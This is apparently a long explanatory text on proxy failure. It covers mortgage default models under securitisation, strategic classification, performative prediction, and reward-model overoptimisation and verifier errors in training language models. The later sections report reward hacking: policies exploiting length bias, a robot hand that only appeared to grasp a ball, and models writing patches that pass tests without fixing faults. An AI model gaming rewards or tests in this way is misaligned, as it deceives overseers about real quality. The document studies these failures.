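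Investors relied on hard information, meaning facts an outsider can verify. The main ones were the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) and the FICO score. The FICO score summarises a person's credit history as a number, usually between 500 and 800, and excludes income and savings. A careful lender could also collect soft information, such as whether the borrower's job was secure or whether an appraiser had exaggerated the home's value.

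Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and ten of them would default, costing $50,000 each. Checking all 100 costs the lender $50,000 and identifies eight of the ten who would default. A lender that keeps its loans avoids $400,000 of losses. If it sells a random nine in ten of its loans to investors, it avoids only $40,000 of its own losses, which is less than the checks cost. Investors would gain from the checks but cannot tell whether the lender made them, so they pay the same either way. In Rajan and colleagues' model, investors foresee this and pay less for every loan, but the lender still has no reason to check.

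Interest rates suggest that lenders stopped using soft information. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates on new subprime loans, but by 2006 they explained almost 50 per cent. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially those with low scores, for whom soft information matters most. Meanwhile, the average score rose from 611 to 636, so borrowers looked safer on the main reported measure, but the share of loans with little or no proof of income or assets rose from about 25 to 45 per cent.

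### A default model and its errors

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised a smaller share. It estimated the probability that a borrower would default within two years as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

where s is a weighted sum of the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few other terms of the loan. They fitted separate weights for loans with full and with low documentation. They then kept the weights fixed and predicted defaults on loans issued from 2001 to 2006.

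The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the errors grew. It predicted that about 6 per cent of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9 per cent did. The table shows the average error for the next two years, in percentage points, along with the errors that remained when Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and allowed for house prices.

| Year of loan | Original model | Refitted each year | Refitted, with house prices |
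|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The errors were largest where a loan officer's judgment should have mattered most. They were larger for borrowers with low scores, for those who borrowed a large share of the home's value and, in loans issued from 2003 onwards, for those who supplied little documentation. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used low-documentation loans from the late 1990s to predict defaults on similar loans issued in 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was less widespread. The average error was close to zero.

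Falling house prices explain a good part of the later errors, as the last column shows. In that column, the model uses the actual change in prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. But the model also underestimated defaults on loans from 2004 and earlier, most of which occurred before prices fell.

Borrowers might also have manipulated their credit scores. If so, their scores should have dropped soon after they received the loan, most often among people with low scores. Rajan and colleagues found such drops more often among people with high scores. The main change was therefore probably in how lenders used unmanipulated scores. This is an example of the Lucas critique, since the model's weights depended on how lenders behaved when the data were collected.

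Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, cast doubt on how much of the models' failure securitisation explains. They tested default models on millions of mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. Private firms securitised hardly any mortgages after 2008, yet the models kept failing. A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2009 predicted 42 per cent too many defaults among those from 2015, even when it used the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment. Lax screening cannot cause a model to predict too many defaults. Random forests, a more flexible machine-learning method, usually did worse than the standard model.

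Default models fail whenever conditions change, so some of the errors before 2008 would probably have occurred without securitisation. But a general economic change does not easily explain why the errors were larger for low-documentation loans, since lenders made these in largely the same neighbourhoods as fully documented loans.

### The dispute over a score of 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) tested whether securitisation made lenders less careful by looking at loans to borrowers with credit scores around 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, had warned in the 1990s about borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that investors turned this advice into a rule of thumb, so lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 620 rather than 619. Borrowers with these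 two scores are almost equally risky, so a jump in defaults at 620 would suggest that lenders had checked the borrowers who scored 620 less carefully.

Among low-documentation loans issued between 2001 and 2006, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above should have been slightly safer, but their default rate was half a percentage point to one percentage point higher, against an average of 5 per cent. Fully documented loans showed a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no significant jump in defaults. This fits the theory, because soft information adds less when the lender already has proof of income.

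In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman interpreted the jump differently. They pointed out that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to examine applicants with scores below 620 with particular care. The companies also built the cutoff into software that lenders used even for loans they intended to keep.

A cutoff like this can make sense for a lender that never sells a loan, because each check has a fixed cost. Suppose a check costs 1 per cent of the loan and catches a fifth of the people who would default, and that a default loses the whole loan. The check pays for itself only if the risk of default is above 5 per cent. Just below that risk, the lender checks nobody, and about 50 of every 1,000 borrowers default. Just above it, the lender checks every applicant, rejects ten of the 50 who would default, and lends to the other 990, of whom 40 default. The default rate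 therefore jumps from about 4 to 5 per cent as scores rise past the cutoff, although the lender bears every loss itself.

Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders had kept, which were missing from the main data that Keys and colleagues used. Among loans issued from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not rise. The cutoff also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had shut down.

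Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two markets, since private investors used the 620 rule but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not. A later paper, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), included loans kept by banks and again found an effect on low-documentation subprime loans, through both the number of loans lenders sold and the speed of sale. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, because both kinds of buyer had owned 18 per cent of the loans in their sample at different times. They also argued that studying only low-documentation loans could bias the result, because deciding how much paperwork to demand is part of screening.

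Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about 620, because lenders had a reason to treat borrowers differently at that score whether or not they sold the loans. But their argument does not undermine the results on default models, which compare loans over time and do not depend on the cutoff. Lenders could have become less careful on both sides of 620 as securitisation spread.

### Strategic classification

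Subprime borrowers do not seem to have manipulated their scores much, but applicants can often change the figures on which a decision depends. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books their parents own, because this number predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. This is the adversarial mechanism, and Hardt and colleagues asked how to design a rule that accounts for it.

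"Strategic Classification" describes a game with two moves. A decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which gives each person 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so someone whose original features would be rejected changes them only if a change that leads to acceptance costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants to maximise the share of people who receive the correct decision for their original features.

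*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has an example with one feature, a score, in which everyone at 50 or above is qualified. Suppose each extra point costs 0.7, so that it is worth adding two points for 1.4 but not three for 2.1. The table shows the results when the decision-maker sets the bar at 50 and at 52.

| Original score | Qualified | Bar at 50 | Bar at 52 |
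|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | no | rejected | rejected |
| 48 | no | pays 1.4, accepted | rejected |
| 49 | no | pays 0.7, accepted | rejected |
| 50 | yes | accepted | pays 1.4, accepted |
| 51 | yes | accepted | pays 0.7, accepted |
| 52 | yes | accepted | accepted |

The higher cutoff makes every lending decision correct, but applicants who were already qualified now have to pay to raise their scores by two points, even though the increase is not evidence of their creditworthiness.

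A lottery can remove this cost. Suppose the chance of acceptance rises by a third with each point, from zero at 48 to certainty at 51. An extra point is then worth two-thirds, slightly less than the 0.7 it costs, so nobody pays for one. But the lottery accepts a third of the unqualified people at 49 and rejects a third of the qualified people at 50. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) analyses random rules in the same kind of game. The best random rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a lottery in which every chance is zero or one.

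With many features, finding a good rule can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change equals the cost of the new state minus that of the old one, as with buying books. For general costs, they proved that even finding an approximately best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right. But they had to model the spammers' responses, so the test does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

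The model also assumes that no change people make is a real improvement. This fits the example of unread books, but a borrower who raises a credit score by paying off debts may have become a safer borrower. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, covers models in which people can improve as well as game the rule.

### Rules fitted to anticipate manipulation

The economists Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart studied numerical prediction rules that are fitted to honest data but used on people who will manipulate theirs. For each possible set of weights, their method adjusts the training data to reflect how people would have manipulated it in response to those weights. It then picks the set that predicts best on the adjusted data.

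Suppose an honest figure x predicts an outcome of exactly x, so ordinary fitting gives it a weight of 1. People inflate the figure more when it counts for more, by 75 per cent if the weight is 1 and by 50 per cent if the weight is two-thirds. A weight of 1 therefore makes the predictions 75 per cent too high, while a weight of two-thirds gives ⅔ × 1.5x, which is exactly x, because the lower weight offsets the inflation that remains. If everyone instead inflated the figure by the same amount, subtracting a constant from every prediction and keeping the weight at 1 would correct the error.

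This requires knowing how hard it is to manipulate each kind of behaviour. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, estimated this using data on how people in Kenya used their phones, and built the estimates into the rule. In a large field experiment, the resulting rules outperformed ones fitted in the standard way. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people chose how to respond, but the estimates for phone habits may be of little use for predicting manipulation in other settings.

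### Performative prediction

A prediction can also change the outcome without any manipulation. If a bank thinks a borrower is risky and charges a high interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* notes that this theory makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model, whereas most other theories start from what people want.

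Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between stable and optimal models. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from its own use, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that results from its own use. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the numbers in that example can also describe borrowers.

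Suppose half of all borrowers belong to a riskier group with a 70 per cent chance of default, and half to a safer group with a 30 per cent chance. For each point the bank's prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the true chance of default rises or falls by 0.2 points. If the bank predicts 70 per cent for the riskier group, 74 per cent default. It retrains and predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. The prediction soon settles at 75 per cent, which matches the actual default rate.

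However, a different model has a lower error than this stable one, and the lowest of any. It predicts that about 83 per cent of the riskier group will default, and about 77 per cent do. For the safer group, it predicts about 17 per cent, and about 23 per cent default. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its more extreme predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore exaggerate the riskier group's risk and cause more defaults in that group.

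Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough around a single lowest point, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, it may never converge.

Traffic forecasts show why the size of the response matters. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a delay, so that the actual delay is 18 minutes minus half the predicted delay. If the app first predicts 10 minutes and then always predicts the most recent actual delay, its predictions are 10, 13, 11.5 and 12.25, and they settle at 12. If drivers respond three times as strongly and the delay is 30 minutes minus one and a half times the prediction, a prediction of 12 minutes would still come true. But the app now predicts 10, 15, 7.5 and 18.75, and the swings keep growing.

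Using older data can reduce these swings. In the second case, an app that predicts the average of all the delays so far would predict 10, 15, 11.25 and 11.9, and approach 12. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) found, in theory and in experiments, that retraining on past data as well as the latest converges better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a related remedy that penalises large changes between successive versions of a model.

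Neither remedy guarantees a good result, because a stable model can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error on its own data. It also describes a student who stops studying after hearing a prediction of failure. The prediction then looks correct, and retraining would not reveal that a different prediction might have led to a better grade.

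Mortgage lending fits this theory only loosely. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but the default model fitted to loans from the late 1990s became less accurate each year as securitisation spread. Refitting it annually cut the errors by about two-fifths, but they remained large because lenders' behaviour kept changing. Kiefer and Mayock also fitted models to loans from a mix of good and bad economic years, which generally made the standard model more stable but did little for the random forest.

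## Reward models trained on human preferences

Models that predicted mortgage defaults in the United States became less accurate as lenders changed how they screened borrowers. Reward models for chatbots have a similar weakness, but training itself causes the change by moving the chatbot towards responses unlike the ones people judged. In most experiments, the responses improve at first, then stop improving or get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising.

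### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They started with a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. Paid labellers then read posts and chose the better of two summaries, about 65,000 times in all. The reward model learned to predict these choices by minimising the average of

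loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))).

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen summary one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen summary one point below. Training therefore raises the scores of summaries like those people chose and lowers the scores of summaries like those they rejected.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

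Stiennon and colleagues also trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, optimising some much more heavily than others, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimised policy wrote long, odd, low-quality summaries that still conveyed roughly what the post was about.

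ROUGE, an older proxy, is a formula that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they optimised the reward model. A learned proxy can therefore be much better than a simple formula and still be vulnerable to overoptimisation.

### The overoptimisation curves

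Tracing how response quality rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised would take a very large number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which always marked the higher-scoring response in a pair as better. They generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored them with the gold model. The gold score served as the true objective, so they could measure that objective as often as they liked.

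Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold reward. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted

R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

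The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.2, with the number of draws needed to reach each point.

| d | KL divergence | Responses drawn | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 196 billion | 0 |

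In this example, the first six draws give almost two-thirds of the greatest possible gain, and going from 147 draws to 1,400 adds very little. Losing the whole gain would take 196 billion draws. Best-of-n sampling with these coefficients is therefore more likely to waste computation than to do serious harm.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b). For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. The formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

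The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger. The formula was chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the new results well when it was then tested on up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A divergence of 10 may be past the peak for best-of-n sampling but well before it for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

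They connected the coefficients to the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the difference between its slope and a as regressional failure. They attributed b mostly to extremal failure, since the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may give higher scores for length well beyond the point where it helps. This interpretation is plausible because regressional failure with normal noise cannot make the gold reward fall, but they did not test the mechanisms separately.

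Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so drawing more responses does no harm. The paper also cites theoretical work on best-of-n and similar methods in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

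### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models increased the policy's gains and weakened the later decline. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly the same across reward model sizes, while b fell smoothly as size increased. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. In the summarising experiments, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

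A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with. But the two policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's flaws sooner. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can.

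### Limits of an artificial gold reward

Using a gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it leaves out some of the difficulty of learning from human preferences. The gold and proxy models were both built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. The experiment also cannot detect any difference between what the gold model rewards and what people want.

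One question Gao and colleagues used was a riddle: what is full of holes but holds water? The best of ten responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Scores for single questions vary a lot, but here the gold model, which served as the "true" objective, was itself wrong.

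Real labellers can make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted the labellers' judgments perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour too.

Other evidence suggests that the curve's general shape is not just a product of the artificial setting. Stiennon and colleagues found a rise and fall with real labellers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, also reports experiments with human labels, in which people's preference for the policy's responses rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

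Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, checked the start of the curve against human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They derived a formula for the gain from gently shifting probability towards items with high proxy scores:

gain = A·d + B·d².

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-n curve, with B in place of −b, but they calculate the coefficients from the ratings instead of fitting them to the results of optimisation. The first coefficient, A, is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and human ratings, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, A is about 0.71.

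Choi and colleagues calculated both coefficients from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70 per cent. Predictions using both A and B were more accurate than those using A alone, so the curvature is measurable even near the start. They tested the formula only up to a divergence of 0.1, about half the divergence produced by choosing the better of two responses, so the results do not show where human approval would peak. When they trained a real policy, the gain was only about half of what the idealised shift would give at the same divergence.

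### Noise in preference labels

Gao's gold model labelled consistently, but people often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60 to 75 per cent in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), where guessing would give 50. Even the researchers who designed the summarising task agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some is probably real difference in taste.

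Errors in labels, like a verifier's errors, can be random or can depend systematically on a feature of the response, such as its length. Random errors mainly make the data less informative. Suppose people truly prefer response A to response B 60 per cent of the time, and random mistakes reverse a quarter of the labels. A then wins 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40, or 55 per cent, of the recorded comparisons. A still leads, but its margin over 50 per cent has halved, so a developer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the preference equally reliably.

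*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests this on reward models trained with deliberately corrupted labels. With clean labels, average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84 per cent. It fell to 76 per cent when half of the labels were arbitrary, and to 53 per cent when all were. Systematic shifts in the ratings did less damage, leaving accuracy between 81 and 85 per cent. Such shifts may mostly change how strongly a rating favours a response rather than which response it favours. The result does not show that systematic errors are generally harmless.

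A bias towards longer text is more troublesome. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored it higher 63 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by writing more. In the *AlpacaFarm* experiments, choosing the best of 16 responses roughly doubled their average length, from 278 to 570 characters. The labellers also liked longer responses, so part of the bias came from their preferences rather than from errors in learning them.

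Random noise in the labels can contribute to overoptimisation by making the reward model less accurate. *AlpacaFarm* compared human labels with labels from GPT-4. A single GPT-4 prompt gave very consistent labels, and the resulting policies showed no overoptimisation, even when the researchers chose the best of 1,024 responses. When they used 13 different simulated annotators and randomly reversed some labels, overoptimisation appeared, much as it did with human labels.

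But noise cannot be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with perfectly consistent labels. Coste and colleagues repeated their experiment with openly available models, and single reward models led to overoptimisation both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels wrong. Consistent labels are also not always better. People preferred responses from the policy trained on human labels to those of a fixed reference model 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, 43 per cent for the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels and 44 per cent for the starting model.

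The amount of noise in real datasets is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noisy labels make up under 4 per cent of HelpSteer, 39 per cent of HH-RLHF and 48 per cent of SHP, all public datasets of human preferences. If random errors had reversed 48 per cent of the labels, the data would be almost useless, so the highest estimates probably include real disagreement between people. The same paper argues that noise is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, a dataset's average error rate could understate the error rate on difficult questions.

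### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Let K be the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows, and let M be the number of comparisons. The attainable gain grows roughly as

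√(min(K, log M)).

The smaller of the two quantities, data or budget, limits the developer's gain, so increasing only the larger one adds nothing.

They proved this for a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses is suitable for any given prompt. The proof of the upper limit combines two bounds.

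The first bound comes from the budget. A starting policy that knows nothing about rewards earns the average reward. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much a new policy can gain by moving a distance K away from it. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The formula from Choi and colleagues gives the same value to first order if the proxy matches human quality perfectly.

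The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. For normally distributed rewards, the best of them exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Putting the bounds together gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

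The table shows this limit when σ is 1 and one response in 100 suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons | Budget K = 4 | Budget K = 8 | Budget K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.83 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 1 million | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| 10 million | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.90 |

Using a hundred times as much data raises the limit by about a quarter with a budget of 12 but makes no difference with a budget of 4.

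Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to this limit. One way is to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all using no more than M comparisons. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response that its budget allows. The ranking covers far fewer than 2M responses, but the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M. The method therefore achieves at least about 71 per cent of the limit when both the budget and the data are large.

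Noisy labels do not change the upper limit, because its proof does not require correct labels. Aouad and colleagues score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and use these scores to show that the gain still grows at the same rate. Labelling errors are independent in their model, so they average out as the number of comparisons grows. But more comparisons would not correct a consistent bias towards long responses, just as repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's software.

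The theory explains why gains stop growing but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, so optimising it too hard wastes effort but does not make the expected result worse. The decline in Gao's curves must therefore come from errors in real reward models that the ideal proxy does not have.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them in 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the peak of its curve, which is the highest average gold reward it reached at any number of responses.

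For the smallest proxy, a formula with √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, and one with log M explained almost as much, 99.0 per cent. Formulas with √M and M explained only 80.3 and 57.1 per cent, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for the square root of log M was clearer for the larger proxies when labels were clean. In the noisy runs, where 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the clean ones, the fits were somewhat worse. The formula with √(log M) explained about 95 or 96 per cent of the variation in those runs, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

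The noise in these runs was also fairly mild for its frequency. Labels were most likely to be reversed when the two gold scores were almost equal, so most mistakes were on pairs where the choice mattered little. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results may partly reflect the variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

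Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the budget by log 10, or about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing about ten times as many responses. Since p is hard to measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one. They only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy or using human preferences. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n sampling, so a budget that works for best-of-n could be far too small for training.

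### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO still gives each response y an implicit reward, proportional to log(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the probability under the trained policy and q is the probability under the starting one. DPO might lead to less overoptimisation, since the policy has no separate reward model to exploit.

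In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 judge the results. With looser limits on divergence, the models were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once, but the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the problem is intrinsic to training on preferences, but that claim seems too strong given this exception.

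Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that the curve has a peak than that it follows a particular equation.

Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the small share of possible responses that any dataset covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO then requires only that the ratio between the probabilities of A and B stay the same as at the start. If all three were equally likely at the start, a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B fits the data perfectly, but so does one that almost always answers C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, DPO,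 IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to responses that were not in the data.

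## Automatic checkers of mathematics and code

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifier. Verifiers also make mistakes, though many researchers expected them to prevent reward hacking. Training can tolerate many random mistakes, but it may be ruined by a single kind of mistake that the policy can learn to cause.

### Training on checked answers

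Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems that come with a known answer or a set of tests. The policy writes several responses to each problem, and the verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it does not. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

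Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted responses have an advantage of about 1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

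*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised this approach with its R1 model and that most open reasoning models now depend on it. Verifiers cost little to run and need no human labellers. They also seemed hard to game, because a program that compares two numbers ignores length and a confident tone. An earlier survey argued that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and invented reasoning.

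### Which way verifiers err

Answer matchers, which compare a response's final answer with a stored one, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers on mathematics problems. More than 99 per cent of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 per cent of correct responses on average and 22 per cent on a harder dataset. They rejected correct responses from stronger models more often, partly because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers.

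Many of these rejections have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and tested four matchers on them. The strictest accepted 53.8 per cent and the most lenient 95.2 per cent. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of one matcher's failures. Two settings of the same software gave different results for half of the answers, so two research teams could report quite different accuracy for the same model. But models do not use all these forms equally often, so the figures are not error rates in training.

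Xin also found a matcher that accepted wrong answers. It allowed an error of one part in 10,000, presumably to accommodate rounding, so it accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was at least 10,000, but not when it was smaller.

Test suites can accept incorrect programs because they try only a limited number of cases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran the successful patches beside the correct fix. For 22.4 per cent of tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. The figure rose to 57.8 per cent with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well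 as on the tests. Some of these differences may not matter, because only 21.8 per cent of tasks had a patch from the stronger model that differed on a case mentioned in the fault report.

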